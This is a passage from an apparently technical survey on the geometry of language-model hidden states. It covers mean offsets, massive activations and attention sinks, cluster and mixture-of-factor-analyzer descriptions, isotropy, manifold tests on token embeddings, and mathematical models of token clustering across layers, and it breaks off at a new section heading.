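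A probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from hidden states, can also come to use the mean vector. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on Pythia models to predict, among other things, the logarithm of a token's frequency. This log frequency averaged −6.93 over the training set, so the probe's bias had to move from about 0 to −6.93. But the Adam optimizer moves a bias by roughly the learning rate per step, which added up to only 1.46 over the whole run.

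When the hidden states kept their mean, the probe could shift its predictions by giving weight to the mean direction, which the researchers call a "surrogate bias". In Pythia-410M, the probe's R² (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average) was 0.66. Subtracting the mean from only the hidden states prevented this shift, and R² fell to −2.75, although the predictions still rose and fell with the correct values almost as well as before. Subtracting the average from the targets as well raised R² to 0.51.

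Centring the inputs made little difference to the study's main results. The measure of how strongly the loss depends on each concept's directions had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 between the centred and uncentred versions. The order of events in training was also the same for 11 of the 12 concepts. Centring thus matters most when a probe has its own offset to fit, because that alone can make its weights point along the mean.

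Another possible reason the mean state persisted in the 50-million-parameter experiment is that the output biases learned too slowly to replace it. At the learning rate in Wang's paper, 8,000 steps could move each bias by only about 3, while the log frequencies of common and rare tokens differ by 10 or more. A longer run or faster-learning biases would test this explanation.

### How a massive activation forms

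Massive activations also hardly change with the text, but they are much more local. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values up to 100,000 times larger than others in the same model. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in 2 of the 4,096 channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A different team, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), worked out the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models.

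The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This map turns the hidden state towards a particular direction s. The token's position matters far more than its meaning. In all seven models tested, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. Full stops and line breaks end up in a similar state because, in many attention heads in early layers, they attend mostly to themselves.

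An early feed-forward block then amplifies the result. These blocks multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with its square. If x is the normalized hidden state, the output in channel k is approximately

λ_k (s·x)².

Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output. The factor λ_k is very large for only a few channels, and these channels share the direction s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the fourth of 64 blocks.

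The values persist in the residual stream because later blocks usually add only a hundredth or a thousandth as much to these channels. Near the end, one or a few blocks largely cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, block 62 does this, and the hidden state returns to an ordinary length before the final prediction.

In the middle layers, normalization removes nearly everything that distinguishes one token with massive activations from another. For example, a hidden state with values of 2,000 and 1,000 in two channels and about 1 in the other 4,094 has a length of about 2,237. RMSNorm without its gain rescales that length to 64, which reduces the two large values to 57 and 29 and the others to about 0.03. Two tokens that share the large values and differ in everything else then have a cosine of 0.999. Every attention block in the middle of the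 model therefore receives almost the same vector from these tokens, whatever the text. For this reason, Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters, meaning activations that behave like stored weights.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced massive activations to one early layer. They found that the hidden state then keeps nearly the same direction across later layers and across texts. Their main example, Qwen3-4B, adds no special start token, so the constant vector can't simply be the embedding of a token that opens every text. The model has to construct it from whatever word comes first.

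### The link to attention sinks

An attention sink receives the attention weight of a head that has nothing useful to retrieve, because the head's weights must add up to one.

The constant vector makes this easy. A head computes a key for each position by multiplying the normalized hidden state by a matrix. For a token with a massive activation, only the few large channels contribute noticeably, so its key lies in a space of one or two dimensions and barely varies between texts. In some heads, queries from other tokens align better with this key than with ordinary keys, so the first token gets a high score by default.

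The head must also retrieve almost nothing from the sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) tests this in a small artificial task with 32 positions. When the correct output was the unchanged input, so that attention should add nothing, queries put 99.3 percent of their attention on the sink. When the correct output was zero, so that attention had to cancel the input, they put only 1.2 percent there, less than the 3.1 percent that an even spread would give. The sink's learned value vector was close to zero. Replacing it with an ordinary one changed the output considerably, so the large attention weights had little effect only because they retrieved almost nothing.

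### Separating the two

Massive activations and sinks usually occur at the same tokens. To test whether one requires the other, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, most of them on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio in the table measures how many attention heads have a strong sink.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
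|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, fixed | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

Normalizing each block's output limits how much the block can add to the stream. Doing so removed most of the massive activation but didn't affect the sinks. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a few huge values can't shrink the others. Models that used it had even more sinks, again at the first token, but no massive activations. In the last row, when the training loss excluded predictions made from short contexts, most sinks disappeared and the largest activation grew elevenfold.

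A gate multiplies a head's output by a number, so it can switch the head off. A gate that depended on the current hidden state nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations, but one with a fixed setting did not. This suggests that a sink does more than supply a constant bias, since the share of attention given to the constant can vary with the query.

The gate's position seems to matter. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a gate halved the largest activations, from 74.9 to 36.2 on average, while attention to the sink fell by 17 percent, a drop no larger than the variation between random seeds. It also cites a larger experiment in which a gate placed directly after the value computation cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 and left about 30 percent of attention on the first token.

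Perplexity hardly changed in any version in the table, so a transformer can learn to predict text about as well without massive activations, most sinks, or both.

### Removing them from trained models

A model that developed massive activations during training may still depend on them. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) took three trained models and held the three channels with the largest values in each at zero or at their median after every layer.

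| Model | Attention on first token, before → after | Loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Doing the same to three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. The original intervention raised Llama's loss above 11.8, the loss from treating all 128,256 tokens as equally likely. Llama's attention sink also disappeared, and the attention it had absorbed spread over many tokens, while attention to the current and previous tokens did not change. Li concludes that Llama's sinks depend on a narrow set of channels and that GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, produce theirs in another way. The test used only eight short texts, but the effects are very large.

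Other experiments weaken this contrast. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single channel in Llama 3.2 1B whose value at the first token, just before the amplifying block, switches the massive activation on or off. Lowering that value from 8.8 to below −7.5 removed the massive activation, but the first token still received 46 percent of the attention in the next layer, down from 89 percent. This suggests that something other than the massive activation can support part of a sink, even in a Llama model.

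*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that GPT-2's sink does depend on the large channels. The researchers zeroed the parts of the key matrices that read three of these channels, rather than changing the hidden state. This weakened the sink, while zeroing three random parts had almost no effect. Normalization may explain how the two GPT-2 results are compatible. If one deletes the huge values from the hidden state, normalization enlarges the remaining values, which in the worked example would grow from 0.03 to about 1. Information about the token's position that had been too weak to matter could then attract attention in place of the missing channels. Zeroing parts of the key matrix leaves the normalized vector unchanged.

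The same enlargement makes the loss harder to interpret, because clamping removes a constant and also releases all the token-specific content that the constant had been suppressing. Li also clamped whole channels, which changed ordinary tokens, where these channels can be large too. The damage in GPT-2 and Pythia, where the sink survived, shows that the channels do something besides supporting sinks, but not what else they do.

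A milder test is to replace a massive activation with its average value, which should do no harm if the model uses it as a fixed bias. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) applies this test to a wider range of models and warns that the bias explanation may not hold for every architecture.

Shi and colleagues masked a tenth of the dimensions in Qwen3-4B's attention input, choosing those that RMSNorm's gain amplifies most. This made the first token's direction less fixed and weakened the attention sinks. Scores on five benchmarks each rose by less than one point. They argue against removing sinks entirely, because moderate weakening worked better.

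### The role and the channels that fill it

The largest channels differ between random seeds, so a model may not need those particular channels. McClendon and colleagues removed them from Pythia-410m at training step 16,000 of 143,000. Removing one of the top three lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects, so each channel can evidently compensate for the loss of the others.

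Li clamped the same three channels in the finished model, and attention to the first token rose slightly. Between the two points in training, the channels' share of the sink token's squared length had risen from 55 to 99 percent. The methods differ, since Li intervened at every layer, but the comparison suggests that channels can come to account for nearly all of a vector's length without becoming responsible for its function.

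Outliers also tend to develop even when researchers try to remove them or make them unnecessary. When McClendon and colleagues shrank the weights that write to the largest channel of a 51-million-parameter model and then resumed training, the channel grew back. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with two residual streams. Blocks can overwrite one stream but can only add to the other, which alone determines the prediction. This design was meant to make a makeshift constant unnecessary, but models with 160 and 290 million parameters still developed the usual outlier at the first token, in the add-only stream.

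The size of massive activations depends strongly on weight decay. In McClendon and colleagues' small models, the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same tendency in their 7-billion-parameter model. When they trained it without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, the sink ratio fell to 33.8 percent, and the perplexity got slightly worse. This is consistent with how normalization works, because once a few channels dominate a vector, making them larger hardly changes the normalized result.

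Chen, Lin and Yao propose that training produces values far larger than prediction requires because these large values keep gradients small. A token that receives attention from many later positions also receives gradients from all of them, and a hidden state with a large norm reduces these gradients. McClendon and colleagues report that when Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients in another way, massive activations shrank but the attention sinks remained. If the proposal is right, massive activations are partly a by-product of keeping training stable, although the finished model has come to rely on them.

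### Which parts of the offset matter

The mean and the massive activations are easy to confuse because both appear as large values in a few channels. For a text of 2,048 tokens, a model with 1,024 coordinates has about 2.1 million values per layer, so the largest 0.1 percent are about 2,100 values. Massive activations in three channels at the first token account for only three of these. The extreme values that Cao and colleagues attributed to the mean must therefore come mostly from channels that are large at many positions.

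There is strong causal evidence that trained models depend on massive activations. Clamping three channels out of thousands destroys a trained model's predictions, while clamping random ones does almost nothing. The evidence that the mean of ordinary hidden states plays a causal role is thin. The mean distorts cosines and low-precision arithmetic, and in one unusual model it encodes a sensible default prediction, but none of these experiments removed it from a trained transformer while leaving the massive activations in place. That experiment would take little compute. Until someone runs it, the mean can be called privileged only in a statistical sense.

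The massive activations are privileged in the causal sense, but a hidden state that contains one lies further from the origin, and from the mean, than almost any other point in the cloud. It is central in the sense that it is nearly the same for every text and many attention heads use it as their default. The models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained without massive activations predicted text just as well.

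## Clusters and local regions

Subtracting the mean from a cloud of hidden states removes their shared offset. But if the states form separate clusters, as in the example of code and prose, the new origin may lie in the empty space between them. A single mean is therefore a poor description of several separate clusters, though it describes one continuous cloud well.

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) accepted that most hidden states in models such as BERT fall within a narrow cone. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces inside the cone, and argued that the space is locally isotropic.

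Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, used k-means to find clusters. This method starts with k provisional centroids, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its points and repeats. After they subtracted each cluster's mean, BERT and RoBERTa were almost isotropic but GPT-2 was not. They suggest that Cai and colleagues got a different result for GPT-2 because that study measured isotropy by cosine. This is plausible, because the few high-variance channels that Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2's final layer could stretch a cluster without raising its average cosine.

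### Mixtures of factor analyzers

K-means gives every cluster a centre but no shape. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, add shape with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical method from the 1990s. It treats each hidden state x as if it came from one of K regions:

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centroid of region k. The columns of the matrix W_k are a few local directions, ten in the main experiments, and z holds one coordinate for each direction. The noise ε is the variation that the local directions don't explain, and it is independent in each channel. For example, a hidden state from a region about films might be the region's centroid, plus a shift towards horror, plus noise.

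Each region then has a Gaussian density p(x | k) with covariance W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variances. The method also learns a weight π_k for the share of hidden states that belong to region k. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that x came from region k, which statisticians call the region's responsibility for x:

π_k p(x | k) / Σ_j π_j p(x | j)

Suppose a wide region has its centroid at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. A round region has its centroid at (6, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The point (3.5, 0) is closer to the round region's centroid, so k-means would assign it there. But the point lies 2.5 standard deviations from the round region's centroid and about 1.2 from the wide region's. If the mixture weights are equal, the wide region has a responsibility of 79 percent for the point.

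Fitting the mixture means adjusting all the centroids, directions, weights and noise variances until the observed hidden states are as probable as possible. Using only ten directions per region keeps the number of parameters manageable. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a centroid and ten directions take about 45,000 numbers, while a full covariance matrix for one region would take 8.4 million. The ten-dimensional subspace that the directions span is well defined, but the individual directions have no fixed meaning because rotating them among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged.

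### Regions in Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 mixtures, each with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, to two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two layers of Gemma-2-2B. Each fit used 100 million hidden states from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and started from k-means centroids.

Some regions cover a broad theme. One in Llama contains film and book genres, and its local directions separate fantasy from television and from crime stories. Other regions cover only a single token. The region for "National" has local directions that distinguish sports leagues from government committees and from registers of historic places.

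The researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, label a sample of regions as broad or narrow. Larger mixtures had more narrow regions in both Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, narrow regions came to outnumber broad ones, while most of Llama's regions were still broad in the mixture with 32,000 regions. Gemma's hidden states therefore seem to group mainly by token and Llama's mainly by topic, but nobody has established why.

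A topic often covers several neighbouring regions, as with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest regions, and 20 percent shared a theme with all three. A comparison with three randomly chosen regions would show how much of this is due to proximity.

The main rival method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and writes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. All of its directions start from the same origin, while a mixture measures local variation from thousands of centroids. Measured by vector length, Shafran and colleagues judged 96 percent of the mixture's contribution to a hidden state interpretable, compared with 29 percent for the autoencoders. But the tests differed. People judged whether a hidden state's neighbours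 within its region shared a concept, while a language model judged whether existing descriptions of the autoencoders' directions fitted the text.

The researchers' figures show autoencoders reconstructing hidden states more accurately than the 32,000-region mixture at only two of the four layers, although the researchers write that autoencoders are more accurate in every setting. Using only k-means centroids, without the local directions, raised the squared error by 30 to 50 percent, so the shape of a region carries a good deal of information.

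### Steering towards a centroid

To test whether centroids affect what a model writes, Shafran and colleagues moved hidden states part of the way towards them:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k

For the autoencoders, they added a multiple of a dictionary direction instead. They started each text with "I think that", tried a range of strengths, and had another language model rate the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the intended concept. The score combined both ratings at the best strength.

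In Gemma, the median score for centroids was roughly double that for autoencoder directions. In Llama it was about a third higher, although layer 8 did less well. Centroids scored higher because they expressed the concept more strongly, though the text was somewhat less fluent. Using more regions did not consistently help, and naming the topic in the prompt worked better than either method. The opening "I think that" may also have favoured centroids, because moving towards a centroid overwrites part of the hidden state, and this opening contains little worth preserving.

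Adding a centroid worked much worse than moving towards it, with a mean score of 0.12 compared with 0.24 in a test on Gemma. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a centroid marks a position rather than a direction. The shared offset offers another explanation. Let m be the overall mean, and write x = m + a and μ_k = m + b. Moving towards the centroid gives

m + (1 − α)a + αb,

which leaves the offset m as it was. Adding a multiple of the centroid gives

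(1 + α)m + a + αb,

which enlarges the offset and so turns the hidden state towards the overall mean. Adding only αb would show which explanation is right.

The researchers compare one centre with many most directly on a benchmark that tests whether a method can find and change a particular piece of information in a model. For facts about places, such as their continent, a single factor analyzer did as well as a mixture. For the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, the mixture scored 80.2 percent in Gemma and 70.5 percent in Llama, while the single analyzer scored about 35 percent in both.

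The single analyzer probably did worse because it had too few directions, rather than because it had only one centre. The mixture used 100 or 250 regions with 25 or 50 directions each, while the single analyzer had the directions of just one region. Principal component analysis also measures everything from one centre, yet it scored 77.9 percent in Gemma and 74.3 percent in Llama.

### Are the regions separate?

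The mixtures contain thousands of local centres because the researchers chose that number, and fitting the same number to any cloud would have produced as many. For example, the stretched Gaussian cloud from the discussion of anisotropy has a standard deviation of 192 along one axis and 1 along each of the other 4,095. With k = 2, k-means cuts it in half and puts a centroid about 153 from the middle on each side. The split accounts for 57 percent of the total variance, although the cloud has no gap and is densest where the cut runs.

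Recognizable themes don't prove that regions are separate either. If nearby hidden states have similar meanings, any division into compact regions will produce themes, even without gaps between the regions, just as neighboring districts of a country can each have a local character with no empty land between them.

*Clozing the Gap* (2026) ran k-means five times on GPT-2's token embeddings and compared the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two groupings agree only as much as chance would predict. Agreement was far above 0, though it fell as the number of clusters grew. This repeatability does not show that the embeddings form separate groups, because k-means would also cut a single stretched cloud in the same place every time.

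Letting a method choose the number of clusters also has problems. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two main clusters, based on embeddings of whole responses rather than hidden states. Every clustering method chose more than two clusters. But when a language model sorted 750 responses by what they compared time to, using only the text, it found one dominant comparison and many less common ones.

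A null model would help settle the matter. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) gives an example from another field. It looked for groups among 619 khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records, and found three. It then ran the same procedure 1,000 times on each of two kinds of artificial data. One was a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real data. The other kept each feature's real values but shuffled them among the khipus, which destroys any relation between features.

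They compared the results by silhouette. A point's silhouette is its average distance to the nearest other cluster minus its average distance to the rest of its own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated clusters. The real khipus averaged 0.06 and the shuffled data averaged 0.26, so the three groups were less distinct than groups in data with no joint structure.

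To test hidden states for clusters, researchers would first have to remove attention sinks, whose extreme vectors would form separate clusters. They could then draw artificial points from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the remaining states, fit the same mixtures to both sets, and compare how much extra regions improve the fit to new points. Any gain on the artificial points would come from the limit of ten directions per region, because a single Gaussian has no clusters. Only a larger gain on the real hidden states would be evidence of structure beyond a single Gaussian.

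A clear difference from the Gaussian would not prove that the regions are separate. For example, many small regions fit points spread evenly around a ring far better than one Gaussian does, even though the ring has no clusters. Showing separation would also require checking that few hidden states lie between neighbouring regions. A comparison with an untrained network is also necessary, because attention can itself draw tokens together over successive layers. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* found that this happens faster with random weights than with learned ones.

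The mixtures show that thousands of local centres are a useful description of hidden states, but whether the latent space has thousands of distinct regions will be unclear until someone makes these comparisons.

### Isotropy against clusters

If hidden states form clusters, this may limit how isotropic they can be. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that strict isotropy, as measured by IsoScore, is incompatible with well-defined clusters.

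Two clusters in a plane show the conflict. Suppose their centroids are at (a, 0) and (−a, 0), and each cluster has variance 1 in both directions. The whole cloud then has variance a² + 1 horizontally and 1 vertically. At a = 0 the clusters coincide and the IsoScore is 1. At a = 1 it is 0.8, and at a = 3, where the clusters are clearly separate, it is 0.2.

A coordinate's variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of points. Mickus and colleagues reason that isotropy therefore requires all pairs to be far apart, whereas a good silhouette score requires pairs within a cluster to be close together. A linear classifier, which compares a vector with one weight vector per label by dot product, also conflicts with isotropy, because its ideal input has all points with the same label at the same position.

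They tested this by training classifiers on four tasks, including predicting whether a film review is positive, and letting training update the embeddings. Over 1,000 updates, silhouette scores rose and IsoScores fell in every task, with correlations between the two ranging from −0.81 to −0.98.

However, the conclusion is too general. Four tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same variance on both axes, so their IsoScore is 1 even though they are perfectly distinct. The argument fails in this case because it drops the denominator of a cosine, as Mickus and colleagues acknowledge. The simplified expression increases with overall distance, while IsoScore only measures whether the variance is even.

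Whether tight clusters force embeddings to be anisotropic depends on the number of clusters relative to the number of dimensions. After mean subtraction, the centroids of K clusters span at most K − 1 dimensions. Two tight clusters in the 384 dimensions of the film-review embeddings must therefore be very anisotropic. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 8,000 clusters, the centroids can span every dimension, so clustering doesn't force anisotropy.

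A classifier can also work well without tight clusters. If the two clusters from the plane, with a = 3, had variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the IsoScore of the whole cloud would be 0.98. A linear classifier would still sort about 99.9 percent of the points correctly using only the axis on which the centroids differ. The silhouette would be close to 0, because the other 4,095 axes contribute almost all the distance between points.

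*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger models spread their hidden states more widely, even for contexts with similar meanings, while weaker models compress them into tight clusters. Next-token prediction ends with a linear classifier over the whole vocabulary, which might seem to favor tight clusters in good models. However, a vocabulary has far more labels than a model has dimensions, and many contexts have no single correct continuation.

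### Do token embeddings form a smooth surface?

A cloud of embeddings may not be a single continuous object. It may, for example, split into clusters. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the broader assumption that token embeddings lie near a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat under enough magnification and has the same number of dimensions everywhere.

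The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. Doubling r doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a flat two-dimensional sheet. In general, the count grows like r to the power of the dimension, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension. If the slope changes significantly, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

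The slope can change with r even on a smooth shape. On a long, narrow strip, it is 2 while r is smaller than the strip's width and approaches 1 when r is much larger. Robinson and colleagues therefore also tested a looser hypothesis, the fiber bundle, which allows a surface to have some thickness. Under this hypothesis, the slope may fall as r grows but may not rise. It would rise at a point on a thin wire attached to a solid ball, or in a small group of tokens close to a larger one.

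The table gives the number of tokens at which the test rejected each hypothesis at a significance level of 0.001. The last column is the number of false rejections expected if every token satisfied the manifold hypothesis, with no correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected | False alarms without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
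| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

The rejections amount to about one token in a thousand, the rate expected from chance alone without a correction for multiple testing. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values include such a correction, and the case for dozens of irregular tokens depends on it. The case for at least one irregular token per model holds regardless, because multiplying each model's smallest p-value by its number of tokens, the strictest common correction, still gives results between 0.0001 and 0.008.

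A rejection means that the surface near the token either isn't smooth or bends more sharply than the test allows. Robinson and colleagues set that limit by inspecting graphs for a random sample of tokens. They stress that a failure to reject is uninformative, so the results don't show that the other 99.9 percent of tokens lie on a smooth surface.

The estimated dimensions are stronger evidence against a single manifold. At small distances in GPT-2, a quarter of the estimates were 20 or lower and another quarter were 531 or higher. The distribution has several peaks, which Robinson and colleagues link to different kinds of token, such as numbers and months, whole English words, and word fragments. One would expect such a mixture if groups of tokens had different local shapes.

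The researchers suggest that irregularities arise at tokens with several meanings, such as "affect" and "wins". Many ordinary English words also have several meanings, so testing this explanation requires a comparison with regular tokens. The researchers also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses. They base this prediction on a theorem about typical transformers, not on a comparison of actual responses.

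These results also limit another definition of a centre. On a smooth, connected surface, the centre could be the point with the shortest average path along the surface to all the others. If token embeddings don't form such a surface, these paths may be unstable or may not exist, so there may be no such centre.

### Apparent middles in two-dimensional maps

Many claims about a central region begin with a picture, and a picture can contain a middle that the original space lacks.

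The simplest maps plot only the first two principal components of each point. The standard Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions has practically no points near its centre, but on such a map it is most crowded in the middle. Both plotted coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, so about 39 percent of the points appear within 1 unit of the middle. A point in the middle of the map is average on two components but may be far from average on the rest.

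Another popular method, t-SNE, turns distances into probabilities that points are neighbours, then arranges the points on the page to match those probabilities. It heavily penalizes separating close neighbours but only lightly penalizes putting unrelated points near each other. Small groups are therefore fairly reliable, while the distances between groups mean little. UMAP, a similar method, also concentrates on neighbours. Robinson and colleagues note that its developers say it may not be the best choice when global structure is the main interest.

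In six or more dimensions, seven clusters can all be equally far from one another, with none more central than the rest. On a flat page, at most three points can be equally far apart, so a two-dimensional map of the clusters has to distort the distances. A compact arrangement puts one cluster in the middle and six around it, which makes the middle cluster look close to all the others and clusters on opposite sides look twice as far apart. Which cluster ends up in the middle depends on the random starting positions.

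The flattening can create other features. Robinson and colleagues illustrate their findings with a picture of Mistral's embeddings that has sharp points and places where the cloud seems to pinch together. The picture shows only three of 4,096 dimensions, so two strands that don't meet can appear to touch. Their statistical test avoids this problem because it uses distances in the full space.

The same approach works for an apparent centre, whether it consists of common tokens or of a chatbot's helpful personas. One can measure how far its members lie from the mean and from other groups in the full space, then compare these distances with those for groups at the edge of the map. Redrawing the map from several random starts shows whether the same group stays in the middle. Mapping a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance shows how much the method itself contributes to the appearance of a centre.

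## How the cloud of hidden states changes from layer to layer

The clusters and centres discussed so far belong to the cloud at a single layer. A region could also be central because hidden states pass through it, or end up in it, as they move through the layers. One branch of theory predicts that hidden states converge on such a region, because attention averages information across tokens and repeated averaging makes their hidden states more alike.

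### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token in a text as a particle and the layer number as time. Normalization without a gain gives every vector the same length, so they set that length to 1 and follow only directions. Token xᵢ moves with velocity

dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ), where aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ).

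The attention weights aᵢⱼ are largest for tokens that point in similar directions, and β sets how strongly the weights depend on that similarity. P removes the part of the weighted average that lies along xᵢ, so the token turns without leaving the sphere. The model has one attention head and no feed-forward blocks, and its query, key and value matrices are the identity at every layer.

For two tokens with cosine c, the rule reduces to

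dc/dt = 2(1 − c²) / (1 + exp(β(1 − c))).

The right-hand side is positive unless the tokens point in exactly the same or opposite directions, so they approach each other at equal speed and meet halfway. Suppose they start at a right angle. With β = 0, attention is uniform, and the tokens are 40 degrees apart after one unit of time and 6 degrees apart after three. With β = 9, each token attends almost entirely to itself, so the tokens start moving about 4,000 times more slowly and need about 460 units to come within 40 degrees. The equations treat one layer as one unit of time, so a model with 32 layers would end long before these tokens met.

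In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, for any number of tokens and any value of β. The final approach is exponentially fast if they all start in the same half of the sphere, which random tokens do whenever there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. In that case the meeting point lies among the tokens' starting directions, so the theory predicts a different centre for each text rather than one for the whole latent space.

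### Clusters that last

In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens gathered into a few groups long before the final collapse. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews later proofs of this behavior. When β is large, tokens that start in well-separated groups first contract within each group, in a time proportional to β. The groups then stay almost still for a time that grows exponentially with β, before merging one pair after another. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) instead considers tokens that start almost evenly spread over the sphere, and proves that, with very many tokens, the system stays near long-lived states whose structure depends on β.

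Normalization affects how fast the hidden states collapse. If a model normalizes the residual stream itself after each block, the gap between the average cosine and 1 shrinks exponentially in Rigollet's simplest case. In Llama models, the hidden states grow, so each update changes their direction less. The gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is depth, so doubling the depth only divides it by four.

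Hidden states collapse together faster in longer texts. If every pair among n tokens has cosine similarity ρ, a token's weight on itself is proportional to exp(β), and its total weight on the others to (n − 1)exp(βρ). The others outweigh the token itself once ln n exceeds β(1 − ρ), and attention then gives every token nearly the same average. With ρ = 0.5, β must be about 14 to prevent this for 1,000 tokens and 23 for 100,000. Rigollet notes that Qwen and some other long-context systems scale attention with the logarithm of the text's length.

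### The first token under causal attention

Models that generate text use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, and P removes that pull, so the first token never moves. The second token moves towards the first, and later tokens follow. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proves that all tokens converge to the first token's position from almost any initial arrangement. The result holds for any β and any query and key matrices, but the value matrix must be the identity.

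In the theory, the first token attracts the others because attending to it adds its vector to theirs. This attraction resembles the attention sinks of trained models, but a sink is useful to an attention head because attending to it adds almost nothing.

The end state depends on the value matrix. Suppose the matrix stretches vectors more along one direction, ξ, than along any other. The first token then turns towards ξ or −ξ, whichever is nearer, and Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that every token ends at one of these two points. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, proved this under a mild condition for symmetric value matrices whose largest eigenvalue (the stretching factor along ξ) is positive. In this case the weights fix the two points, so they are the same for all texts. But the points lie on opposite sides of the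 sphere, and the mean of a cloud divided between them would fall inside the sphere, where there are no tokens.

If the largest eigenvalue is negative, the tokens repel one another, and in simulations they settle into two loose clouds. Karagodin and colleagues found attention heads with this property in the trained model ALBERT.

They also simulated 200 tokens on a circle under causal attention with β = 64. Seven clusters had formed by time 150 and had hardly moved by time 500. Because time represents depth, they consider these lasting clusters more relevant to real models than the final collapse.

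### From the theory to trained models

ALBERT is a natural test case because it reuses the same weights at every layer, as the theory assumes. Geshkovski and colleagues gave it one paragraph from Wikipedia and found that the cosines between the paragraph's tokens moved towards 1 over 24 layers and rose further when they ran 48. However, a growing offset shared by all the tokens would also raise the cosines, so this result does not establish that the tokens form clusters.

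Most current models have different weights at each layer, and their feed-forward blocks can push tokens apart. Karagodin and colleagues say the main practical limits of their theory are that it omits feed-forward blocks and uses the same weights at every layer. As noted earlier, tokens also cluster faster under random weights than under trained ones, which suggests that training counteracts collapse.

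The theory describes the tokens of one text. To learn whether different texts lead to a common region, researchers have to compare hidden states from many texts at each layer.

### Intrinsic dimension in the middle layers

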